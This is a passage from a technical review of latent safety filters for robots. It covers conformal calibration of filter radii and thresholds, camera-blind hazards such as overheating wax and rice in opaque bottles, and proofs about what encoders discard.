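A radius of 2.0 affects the decision only if the safety value varies within it. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. If the value can fall by 0.1 per unit of distance, the lowest value within the radius is 0.3 and the action passes. If it can fall by 0.2 per unit, the lowest value is 0.1 and the fallback policy acts. The search therefore needs a value function that changes gradually, and Cao and Bansal train their margin with the LatentCBF method.

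The filter approximates the lowest value using projected gradient descent, because finding it exactly would be impractical in a space with so many dimensions. It repeatedly moves a candidate state in the direction that lowers the value and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. On the real robot, the filter's computing time averaged 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available. The other filters took 17 or 18.

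A very large ball would contain latent states that correspond to no possible scene, and a low value at one of these could stop the robot unnecessarily. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, using whole held-out runs to calibrate the cap as Seo and colleagues did for their threshold. For the simulated arm, they used 100 runs, allowed 10% of steps and 5% of runs to exceed the limit, and got a cap of 2.0. The search starts with the radius at the cap because the robot has no errors yet from which to estimate a smaller one.

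### What the guarantee covers

Their theorem bounds how often the latent error exceeds the capped radius. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

Here T is the number of steps in the run, α_traj is the share of steps allowed above the cap, and α_cal is the share of runs allowed to exceed α_traj. The last term accounts for the time adaptive conformal inference takes to settle.

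With the settings for the simulated arm, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T. For a run of 100 steps, this is 47%, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. For a run of 24 steps or fewer, it is above 100% and therefore uninformative. Even in a very long run, the error may exceed the radius in 30% of steps, and those could include the few seconds when the arm is next to a vase.

The exchangeability assumption is also most doubtful where the method is most needed. Adaptive conformal inference tolerates any change in the errors, but the cap on how far the filter can widen its search comes from ordinary runs. In a slippery zone, most errors could exceed that cap, so the filter could not widen its search enough to include them. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that recovery movements by the fallback policy can also violate the assumption.

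The theorem also doesn't bound how often the robot fails. Even if the real next state lies inside the ball, the filter needs a correct safety value for it, and the value function was learned from the same faulty world model. In the slippery zone, the search can account for the car being further forward than predicted, but the values inside the ball are still based on normal speed from then on. Added caution at the next step may compensate for this, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

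### A vase and a tomato

In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with the unfiltered task policy, the plain latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, UNISafe and ACoFi.

Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then changed the length of the world model's time step or delayed its camera images by a few steps. With these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often treated the scene as unfamiliar and stalled. Which result is preferable depends on how bad a broken vase is compared with an unfinished task. Their filter also left more tasks unfinished, because the task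 policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

In one run, the plain filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The new filter acted earlier, and when Cao and Bansal decoded the worst latent state its search had found, the image showed the vase toppling.

The task on a real arm was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The experiment repeated 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. When the recordings resembled the training data, every filter prevented many of the failures.

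The methods' results differed more in the other two conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, while the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few. UNISafe did well because the throw was an unfamiliar action. When the images arrived ten steps late (two thirds of a second on this robot), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The delayed images still looked familiar, so the disagreement score hardly changed.

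With 20 failures per condition, that last gap is at most ten runs. The replays also used fixed action sequences, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation. The results therefore support the claim that observed errors reveal problems the other signals miss, but they are less informative about how well a robot would complete its tasks with each filter.

### Late warnings and misread images

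A filter can learn from its errors only after it makes them. If a single action can cause irreversible harm, such as pushing a glass off a table, the correction comes too late to prevent it. The filter saved the tomato because the arm was still holding the pan when the errors began to rise.

The delay also grows with the length of the record if the filter keeps all its past errors. After 19 ordinary steps, the robot in the example needed two large errors to widen its search fully. After 199 ordinary steps, the small errors would hold the radius down until the fifth large error, which brings αₜ to zero and raises the radius to its cap. At 15 steps per second, five steps take a third of a second. A higher λ or a shorter record would shorten the delay, but would also make the radius fluctuate more in ordinary use.

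A gap between prediction and observation doesn't show which of them is wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) used such gaps in simulated driving to reject readings from faulty sensors. That is sensible when dirt covers a camera, but on a slippery road the same rule could discard the images that show the car moving too fast. Acting more cautiously is reasonable in either case, though a fallback policy that relies on a broken camera may be unable to avoid harm.

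The comparison also depends on the encoder representing the scene correctly. Hansen and Wang describe an unfamiliar maze that their model reconstructed with the walls of a maze from its training data, so its predictions started from the wrong walls. If the encoder repeated this mistake with each new image, the predicted and observed latent states could agree while the robot drove toward a real wall missing from both. Cao and Bansal's encoder also takes the predicted latent state as input, as well as the image, so a wrong prediction could affect the observed latent state meant to correct it.

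A small object may have little effect on the measured distance even when it matters a great deal for safety. Suppose ordinary errors in the arm's position contribute 1.0 to the distance and a tilting vase contributes 0.2 in separate dimensions. The total is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, so the vase raises it by only 2%. If the encoder leaves out the vase, tilting it adds nothing. Mootz and colleagues point out that a monitor of model error uses the same latent state as the filter, so it can't distinguish a safe scene from an unsafe one if the encoder maps both to the same point.

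## Hazards the camera cannot see

The filter of Cao and Bansal becomes more cautious when an observed latent state differs from the predicted one. This doesn't help when the danger leaves no trace in the images. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, set up such situations on purpose to see how latent safety filters behave in them. They revised the paper in 2026 under the title *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

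An estimation gap occurs when the robot's observations don't show whether it is in danger now, as when a colour camera views an overheating pan. This causes errors in the failure classifier itself. A prediction gap occurs when a failure is visible once it happens but can't be foreseen, as with a spill from an opaque bottle. The classifier can be perfect in this case, but the world model lacks the information to predict which future will occur.

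### Wax on a hot plate

To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hot plate without letting the wax overheat. The arm could move only up and down, so it had to lift the pan to prevent overheating. They recorded 180 runs with a colour camera and a thermal camera, and labelled failures automatically from the brightness of the wax in the thermal image. They then trained one latent safety filter on colour images alone and another on both colour and thermal images. The task policy held the pan still, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened.

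In 20 trials, the filter with the thermal camera always lifted the pan in time. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials, although it usually took over early enough. Wax brightness averaged 0.59 when it took over, and 0.75 counted as failure. A trial also ended if the filter's own classifier reported a failure, so the pan didn't necessarily overheat in all of the failed trials.

The cause shows up in the world model's predictions, which the fallback policy learns from. Kim and colleagues gave each model five observations from a held-out run, had it predict the next 16 steps (about five seconds) from the recorded actions, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. The colour-only model classified 16% of safe moments as failures, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. Both models missed about a fifth of the real failures. In one run where the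 arm lifted the pan, the colour-only model predicted the movement correctly but also predicted that it would lead to overheating, and a fallback policy trained on such predictions learns not to lift.

The F1 scores from this test are 0.90 for the colour-only model and 0.99 for the other. The difference looks small because the scores were calculated with safe moments as the positive class, and most moments are safe. If we recalculate them with failures as the positive class, they are 0.50 and 0.87.

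### A vehicle that stays on the hot plate

A simulated version of the task shows the same problem with a known temperature. A vehicle drives on and off a round hot plate, warming up while it is on the plate and cooling twice as fast while it is off the plate. Its heat ranges from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.8 counts as failure. In the thermal images, the vehicle gets brighter as it heats up. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks normal until it leaves the plate, then looks burnt even after it cools.

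Kim and colleagues started the vehicle on the plate, cool and stationary, and let each filter control it. The vehicle accelerated off the plate before it overheated when the filter used both kinds of image, but stayed there when the filter used only colour images.

In the colour-only model's predictions, the reachability equation gives staying on the plate the highest value. Suppose that every predicted moment on the plate has a margin of 1, and that leaving reveals a burnt vehicle, with a margin of −1, 30% of the time. Staying then has a value of 1, and leaving has a value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. The fallback policy therefore stays on the plate, which is the only choice that guarantees a failure.

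The labels were correct because they came from the true heat. But Kim and colleagues designed the colour images so that a cool vehicle on the plate and an overheated one looked the same, and a classifier that saw only the image had to give both the same answer. The simulation therefore shows that a filter can learn to avoid what a failure looks like instead of the failure itself, but it doesn't show how common this is with real cameras. The wax experiment is better evidence on that point.

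### Measuring what an image reveals

Engineers would like to find such a gap before they train a filter. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by H(Y) gives a share between 0, for an image that reveals nothing about safety, and 1, for an image that settles the question.

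Researchers can't calculate H(Y | X) directly for camera images, so they estimate it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output. The probe outputs a probability of failure for each image. Its average log loss on held-out runs, H(P, Q), is at least H(Y | X), because no classifier that uses only the image can have a lower average loss. H(Y) − H(P, Q) is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information.

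| Images | Wax: accuracy | Wax: share of information | Vehicle: accuracy | Vehicle: share of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 87% | 0.22 | 86% | 0.18 |
| Thermal | 97% | 0.80 | 98% | 0.91 |
| Both | 98% | 0.85 | 98% | 0.90 |

The colour camera's 87% accuracy on the wax task can be misleading because failures are rare. In the runs that Kim and colleagues used to test the latent states, about 10% of moments were failures, so a classifier that called every image safe would have been right about 90% of the time. Its share of information would be zero, because it would have learned nothing from the image.

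Accuracy can also miss useful information. Suppose that 10% of all images show failures and that a camera lets us sort the images into two groups. One group has 80% of the images and a failure rate of 2.5%, and the other has the remaining 20% and a failure rate of 40%. "Safe" is still the better guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 90%. But the camera separates low risk from high risk, and its share of information is 0.30.

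A low score on this measure can mean that the probe was too simple to find information that is there. The probe also uses one image at a time, while a recurrent world model retains information from earlier ones. The results for wax come from only four test runs.

A high score can also mislead if the image contains a clue that only tends to accompany the hazard. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed five people handling objects with a touch-sensing glove and asked four vision-language models to compare pairs of clips, for example by judging which bottle was fuller. From video alone, the models were right 66% of the time when the property was visible, as in a transparent bottle, and 50% of the time when it was hidden, the same as guessing. After fine-tuning on clips of other people, one model reached 67% on hidden properties, still without touch. Zeng and colleagues suspect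 that it used visual proxies, such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of elastic bands. Such a proxy would also raise a probe's score on similar clips, as if it were information about the hazard itself. A filter that relied on the proxy could fail when it no longer matched the hazard, for instance when someone refilled a bottle that was usually empty.

### Extra sensors during training only

A thermal camera on every robot would solve the wax problem, but it costs money. Kim and colleagues tried using one only during training. Their third world model receives colour images and is trained to reconstruct both the colour and thermal images.

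This can't add information to a colour image, and the encoder's share of information was 0.15, no better than before. But the arm now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so a low score on the mutual-information test doesn't mean that every filter built on those images will fail.

The improvement probably comes from the model's memory. One colour image doesn't show the temperature, but a sequence shows how long the pan has been over the plate and whether the arm has lifted it. The latent state has to track this to reconstruct the thermal image. The share of safe moments that the model, given five steps of history, wrongly classified as failures fell from 15% to 9%. Its F1 score for predicted futures rose from 0.90 to 0.94. It also learned from the thermal images that lifting the pan cools the wax, which the colour-only model had got wrong.

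The robot still timed the lift poorly. The filter with a thermal camera at run time intervened just before the limit, while this filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often much earlier than necessary. Kim and colleagues conclude that it learned relative judgments, such as that lifting is safer than staying, but could not estimate the temperature itself. Lifting early did no harm in their trials, because success only required lifting the pan. A robot that had to melt the wax first would often have lifted the pan too soon.

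The touch experiments of Zeng and colleagues show a similar pattern. Adding a text summary of the glove's readings raised the four models' average score from 50% to 63% when they compared a hidden property across two clips. On questions about a single clip, such as how tight a cap was, the average rose only from 50% to 51%. The models could use a force reading to find the firmer of two balls but not to decide whether a single ball was firm, which is the kind of judgment a safety limit requires.

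*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025), a method for safe reinforcement learning with incomplete observations, provides independent support for training with extra information. During training, its world model and the network that evaluates actions use privileged information that the acting policy doesn't receive. The method outperformed existing safe reinforcement learning methods.

This remedy can narrow an estimation gap when earlier observations contain information about the hidden quantity. But suppose someone heated one pan before the robot switched on its camera and left another cold, and the two look alike. A robot with only a colour camera cannot tell them apart at the start, however much thermal training it has had. Mootz and colleagues prove that, in general, no encoder can separate states that produce the same observation.

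### Rice in an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues studied the prediction gap using a robot arm and an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A spill counted as failure. The camera couldn't show whether there was rice inside, but touch sensors in the gripper gave some indication. They used 650 recorded runs and 50 trials to compare a world model that received colour images with one that also received touch data.

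In the rollout diagnostic, the colour-only model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch sensing did this for only one such sequence.

These low probabilities may be correct. If one in ten bottles that look the same contains rice, and a certain tilt spills only from those, then the correct probability of a spill is 0.1 for each such tilt, including the one that spills. Better training on the same images wouldn't change that. Touch helps because it indicates whether the bottle contains rice. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) describes a more general version of this approach, in which world models for a robot hand learn from both camera images and fingertip touch sensors.

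Unlike the wax filter, the rice filter has no safety value function. It is a model-predictive shield, which checks a short predicted future before each movement. The task policy proposes 16 actions, about a second of motion, and the world model predicts eight latent states along the way. The classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each state, and the shield takes the highest estimate. If it is below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the first eight actions and checks again. Otherwise, the fallback policy holds the arm still.

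The touch reading stays fixed during the prediction because future readings aren't available. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable because touch images change more slowly than colour images.

### Calibrating the shield on spills

A threshold that looks sensible can be dangerous here. With ε = 0.2, the colour-only shield would have accepted more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues therefore set ε by conformal calibration on held-out runs, as the driver warning system of Luo and colleagues does with dangerous driving situations. For each run that ended in a spill, they take the actions that caused it and calculate

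s = 1 − (highest predicted failure probability)

so that s is large when the model failed to see the spill coming. The usual conformal rule picks one of these scores, and subtracting it from 1 gives ε. If a new spill-causing sequence is exchangeable with the old ones, the shield accepts it with a probability of at most α.

Calibration used 50 runs and α = 0.12. If all 50 ended in a spill, the rule selects the 45th smallest score, so ε is the sixth-lowest failure probability the model gave the spills. ε was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

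Both shields now have the same 12% bound on accepted spills, but the colour-only shield has to stop the arm whenever the model estimates at least a 2% chance of a spill. Kim and colleagues describe its threshold as the more conservative of the two. The two numbers don't show how many safe movements each shield blocks, which also depends on the probabilities the models give to safe movements.

In the extreme case where a bottle of rice and an empty bottle look exactly the same, a threshold that blocks 88% of the dangerous tilts with the full bottle will also needlessly block 88% of the same tilts with the empty one.

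The bound applies to spills as a whole, so misses can concentrate in one type of spill. In a maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a filter calibrated to accept 2% of all hazards accepted 15% of those caused by a block that its encoder had left out of the embedding. The bound also covers only one proposed sequence of actions. If the task policy samples its actions at random and proposes a new sequence after each stop, the chance that a dangerous one scores below the threshold rises with each proposal.

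Calibration depends on a fallback that is safe regardless of what the robot can't see. A robot that holds a bottle still won't spill it, whether or not there is rice inside. On the hot plate, the colour-only fallback policy was the problem. A stricter threshold would have made the filter switch to that policy sooner, but the vehicle would still have stayed on the plate. Conformal calibration can therefore make a prediction gap less dangerous, but it can't correct a fallback policy that learned the wrong response because of an estimation gap.

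### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

Another response to a prediction gap is LUCID, which trains a filter against the worst plausible predictions. Seo and Bajcsy tested it on a simulated arm that tips one block so that a second block on top of it slides onto a third. They varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness, which the cameras can't show. One task policy failed 54% of the time, both without a filter and with a filter based on average outcomes. LUCID reduced the failure rate to 19%. The success rate rose from 45% to 73%, so in this case LUCID didn't reduce failures by refusing to do the task.

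They then kept the physical properties fixed, so the remaining uncertainty came from approximations in the world model and from details too small to see in the images, such as a slight difference in the angle of the tipped block. With the same task policy, the average-outcome filter now failed in 39% of runs and LUCID in 18%.

Unlike calibration, this method changes what the fallback policy learns, so the robot can choose a movement that is safe whether or not the block is slippery. If every useful movement is dangerous in at least one plausible case, the robot still has to stop or find a way to learn more. Seo and Bajcsy also point out that LUCID can't recover outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. If no bottle in the training data had contained rice, even the worst plausible future would not include a spill.

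## What an encoder discards and what that costs

A colour camera can't record the temperature of wax, so no encoder can recover it from the image. But an encoder can also leave out a hazard that is plainly visible in the image. A filter may then keep the latent state inside a region marked safe while the robot causes harm. Several recent papers examine when safety shown for the latent state also holds in the real world.

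### A margin for the model's error

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which a barrier function designed in latent space also protects the physical system. One is that a latent state may count as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. If an encoder maps a safe scene and an unsafe one to the same latent state, the filter has to treat both as unsafe.

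The other condition concerns the latent model. Let γ be the largest gap, over all the physical states considered, between how the latent state really moves and how the model predicts it will move. Let h be the latent barrier function, L its steepest slope and α the rate in the barrier inequality, so that in the model h never falls faster than αh. In the real system, model error can make h fall faster by at most Lγ, which gives

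ḣ ≥ −αh − Lγ

When h drops to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and h can't fall further. The engineer therefore needs to place the barrier's zero level far enough inside the safe region that a drop to −Lγ/α is still safe. This margin is proportional to the model's error.

Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The physical state has six numbers, two position coordinates and a heading for each car. The latent state has only three, two for the cars' relative position and one for the heading of the car that the filter controls. A disturbance not included in the model pushes the cars together at a speed of up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5 instead of 4.5. In the simulation, the controlled car reached its goal without coming too close to the other car.

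The example works neatly because Lutkus and colleagues chose the encoder by hand. The distance between the cars follows exactly from what the encoder keeps, and the largest possible disturbance is known. With a learned encoder, γ is a maximum over every state in a region, and test runs can show only that it is at least as large as the worst error observed. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from camera images to future work.

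In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a larger system, a simulated drone that carries a load on a rigid rod through a gate. Their encoder compresses 16 physical quantities to 8 numbers. The largest model error in 547 test steps near the gate was 2.46. After they allowed for this error, all three barriers had negative margins, so the theorem certified nothing. They blame this mostly on extreme swings of the load, which are at the edge of the training data.

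Wu and colleagues also changed how the filter handles noisy sensors. They encode the whole set of drone states that the measurements allow, rather than a single estimate, and use the lowest barrier value in that set. The drone passed through the gate safely in all five attempts, compared with one of five using the single estimate and two of five using that estimate with a fixed margin. Five attempts are too few to show that the set is better than the fixed margin. The method also can't restore what the encoder discards, because two states that map to the same latent state do so even when the sensors are perfect.

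### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which the latent model is exact and the physical state still becomes as unsafe as one likes. It has two variables:

ẋ₁ = u
ẋ₂ = bx₁ − ax₂

The action u changes x₁ directly. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the latent state is z = x₁. The latent model ż = u predicts z perfectly, and γ is zero. But safety depends on both variables through the margin function l = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Let a be negative, so that x₂ grows by itself.

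Suppose a = −1, the controller always outputs u = 0, and two runs start at x₁ = 0. In the safe run, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there. In the unsafe run, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ.

| Time | Latent state in both runs | Action in both runs | Margin in the safe run | x₂ in the unsafe run | Margin in the unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
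| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.46 | −1.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40.3 | −19.2 |

The unsafe run fails at about time 3, and its margin keeps falling without limit. Any monitor that uses only the latent states and actions so far receives the same input in both runs, however long its memory, so it can't raise an alarm in the unsafe run without also raising one in the safe run. This applies to a safety value function, to disagreement between several predictors, and to the gap between predicted and observed latent states, which is zero throughout.

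Mootz and colleagues also prove that no latent barrier can certify this system as safe. To do so, the single number a barrier assigns to z = 0 must be no higher than the true margin of any state the system can reach while z = 0. No number meets this condition, because the true margin has no lower limit across those states.

The result is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because their condition on safe latent states isn't met. For any x₁, a large enough x₂ makes the margin negative, so every latent state corresponds to at least one unsafe physical state and none qualifies as safe. But an engineer who checked only the model's error would miss this, because the error is zero.

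### When a hidden quantity is harmless

Encoders are useful because they discard most of an image, and much of what they discard doesn't matter. The failure above occurs only when three conditions all hold: x₂ never affects the latent state, x₂ grows by itself, and the margin falls without limit as x₂ grows. If any of these is missing, a filter can still work, though sometimes with drawbacks.

In the simplest case, safety doesn't depend on the hidden quantity. The size of x₂ wouldn't matter, for example, if the margin were l = 1 − x₁. A hidden quantity can also affect safety but decay on its own. If a is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ settles into a limited range, and the engineer can allow for the worst value in that range.

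The hidden quantity may also affect how the latent state moves. Suppose the first equation is ẋ₁ = u + cx₂ instead. The robot can then measure ż and calculate x₂ as (ż − u)/c. This works poorly when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in measuring ż becomes an error of 2 in x₂.

Finally, the harm from a hidden variable may be limited. Suppose the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂). The last term never exceeds 0.5, so a filter that keeps x₁ at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe for every x₂, even though x₂ is still hidden and growing.

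For linear systems that meet some technical conditions, such as a bounded visible part of the state, Mootz and colleagues show exactly when the encoder's omissions rule out a safety certificate. No continuous latent barrier can certify the system if safety depends on a quantity that the encoder never reveals and that grows by itself. Otherwise, every suitably calibrated barrier carries over with a finite allowance. An engineer can check which case applies from the system's equations before training any filter. No such equations are available for a robot arm with a bag of candy, so for that kind of task the result describes the danger but doesn't provide a test for it. The result still adds to the mutual-information score of Kim and colleagues, which measures how much an image reveals about safety now but not whether the missing quantity will fade or grow.

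### How much safety can vary behind one latent state

A fiber is the set of physical states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. In the two-variable system, the fiber over z = 0.5 is the vertical line where x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ can be anything. A filter treats every state on this line the same way, so the engineer needs to know how much safety varies along it.

Mootz and colleagues measure this with the fiber defect. The engineer picks one reachable reference state x_z on each fiber. The defect is then

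D(z) = the largest value of l(x_z) − l(x) over all reachable states x on the fiber

The defect measures how much less safe the real state could be than the reference. States that are safer than the reference don't increase the defect, and it is zero if all states in the fiber are equally safe.

Their transfer bound combines the defect with the margin for model error. Suppose that the latent barrier satisfies its inequality in the latent model, that it never exceeds the margin of the reference state, and that the worst defect over all reachable fibers, D̄, is finite. A run that starts with h(z) ≥ −Lγ/α then always satisfies

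l(x) ≥ h(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

The proof starts from the result of Lutkus and colleagues that h never drops below −Lγ/α. The reference state has a margin of at least h(z), and the real state's margin is at most D(z) smaller.

The final expression is zero or negative, so it limits how far the system can go into failure but doesn't guarantee safety. To keep l at or above zero, the engineer has to raise the required barrier value by the whole sum, then check that the robot can still satisfy the barrier inequality at the stricter boundary.

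Mootz and colleagues calculate an example with a = 0.8, b = 1 and u = 0. The latent state stays at 0.5, so the barrier h(z) = 1 − z also stays at 0.5. The hidden x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and drifts toward 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the reference margin is 0.5 and the worst reachable margin is 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The defect is 0.4, and the floor on true safety for this fiber is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The system reaches this floor when x₂ starts at 0.8.

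The same calculation for smaller values of a shows what happens as the hidden quantity dies down more slowly.

| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Floor on the true margin | Latent barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | none | infinite | none | 0.5 |

The barrier is the same in every row, and the latent model is exact in every row. Only the defect reflects the growing danger.

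### Encoders for a cart and a pole

The next example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres to each side of the centre. Safety means staying on the track, so the margin is 1 at the centre and falls linearly to 0 at either end. Suppose an encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Those two numbers are enough to predict the pole's movement exactly, because without friction the cart's position doesn't affect it.

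Mootz and colleagues started two runs with the pole at the same small tilt. The first cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the second started 1.5 metres to one side, moving outward. The latent states and actions were identical in both runs, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

They then trained encoders that compress the four physical quantities into two numbers. Thirty plain encoders learned to predict how the latent state changes and to imitate an expert controller. Thirty others had the same objectives plus a safety readout, which required that a linear formula recover the cart's position from the latent state. The readout reduced the average position error from 13.9 centimetres to 0.6 without making the imitation worse.

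The encoders' model errors did not reflect this difference. The two groups' errors overlapped, and the average was higher with the safety readout (1.29) than without it (0.96). The estimated fiber defect separated the groups completely, with a median of 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for those with the readout. On this track, a defect of 0.8 means that the encoder can confuse the centre with a point 1.6 metres away.

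For each encoder, Mootz and colleagues built a latent barrier and compared its highest value with the total allowance in the transfer bound. If the allowance is larger, the bound can't show safety anywhere on the track. At α = 4, the bound was usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with a safety readout and none of the 29 plain ones. It failed for the plain encoders because their margin for model error averaged about 0.2, which together with a defect of 0.8 uses up the barrier's entire range. With the readout, the margin and defect add up to less than 0.4.

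Whether the bound is usable also depends on α, because the margin for model error is Lγ/α. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a usable bound. None of the plain encoders had one at any of the four values of α tested.

Mootz and colleagues left the thirtieth plain encoder out of this comparison because its cart ran off the track in one of five runs. Its barrier, calibrated on the other four runs, still had a value of 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track. All the other encoders kept the cart on the track, so the comparison shows what the bound can certify, not which encoders drive more safely. The defects are estimates from recorded runs, which may miss the worst states on a fiber. These encoders read the true physical state, which camera-based world models can't do. Mootz and colleagues didn't build a safety filter in this study, and they leave recurrent world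 models as an open problem.

### Why training drops what control needs

An encoder can discard the cart's position because the usual training objectives don't require that information. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that learn by predicting latent states without reconstructing the image. Such training needs a second term that spreads the latent states out, because an encoder could otherwise map every image to the same point and predict it perfectly. The paper proves that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction, meaning every way in which a small disturbance grows unless the controller corrects it.

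The proof describes such an encoder for a linear system with an unstable part and a stable part that evolves by itself. The encoder keeps only the stable part, so it can predict its next latent state without error. Rescaling the latent states gives them exactly the spread that the second term rewards. The training loss is then at its minimum, but no controller that uses only these latent states can stabilise the system.

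One remedy is to train a network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. The latent state then has to contain whatever the actions changed. For linear systems, perfect reconstruction provably preserves every direction the actions can reach within the sequence. In a simulated cart-pole task, a linear controller designed from the latent model succeeded in none of ten trials with standard training and in all ten with action reconstruction. A simulated two-legged walker covered an average of 9.2 metres with action reconstruction and less than 0.7 metres without it.

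However, two planners that searched over whole sequences of actions succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials using the same latent states from the standard cart-pole encoders. The proof shows that training can discard unstable directions completely, but these encoders seem to have kept some information about them in a form that the linear controller couldn't use.

Action reconstruction also does little to make the encoder keep information about a hazard that the robot's actions don't move, such as a block in its path.

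### Counting refusals that safety doesn't require

A filter can respond to missing information by refusing more actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues measure how many of those refusals are unavoidable given the latent state. They use only recorded transitions, each labeled as safe or as a hazard according to what happened next, because the fiber defect requires the true physical state.

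Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so similar latent states and similar actions are grouped into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision needed to accept no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | Accept or refuse |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | Refuse |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | Refuse |
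| 4 | 10 | 0 | Accept or refuse |
| 5 | 0 | 14 | Refuse |

Cells 2 and 3 contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse cells 2, 3 and 5, so it refuses at least those 50 safe transitions. If it accepts every other cell, it refuses exactly 50% of the safe transitions. The same argument works for any table of this kind, so the overlap is the lowest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

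A single hazard can have a large effect on how much the filter refuses. If the filter could accept one hazard in 20, it could allow everything in cell 3, and its refusals would drop from 50% to 30%. The overlap also depends on cell size. With small enough cells, each transition would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero, no matter what the encoder had discarded. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but not as a property of one encoder.

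Real filters usually make finer decisions than this and tolerate a few misses. Mootz and colleagues train a classifier to score each action and calibrate its threshold on held-out hazards, so that the filter accepts a new hazard, exchangeable with those, with probability at most δ. When the filter refuses an action, the robot brakes instead. If braking from a recoverable state always keeps the robot in a recoverable state, one step of filtered control takes it from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one with probability at most δ. These small probabilities can add up over a long run.

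The conformal bound can hold with a poor encoder too, but the filter will then tend to refuse more safe actions.

### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues use these measurements to compare three ways of including safety labels in training. In the simplest, engineers train the world model without labels and then train a classifier on its latent states, as Nakamura and colleagues could do for the candy bag. In the second, engineers add the labels to the world model's own training, so the planner and the filter share a latent state shaped partly by safety. In the third, they train a separate encoder on the labels without changing the world model, so the planner and the filter use different latent states.

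The test was a simulated maze in which a planner steered a ball to a goal. Each episode had one block in a random place. The encoders received two camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes and counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of hazards.

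| | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

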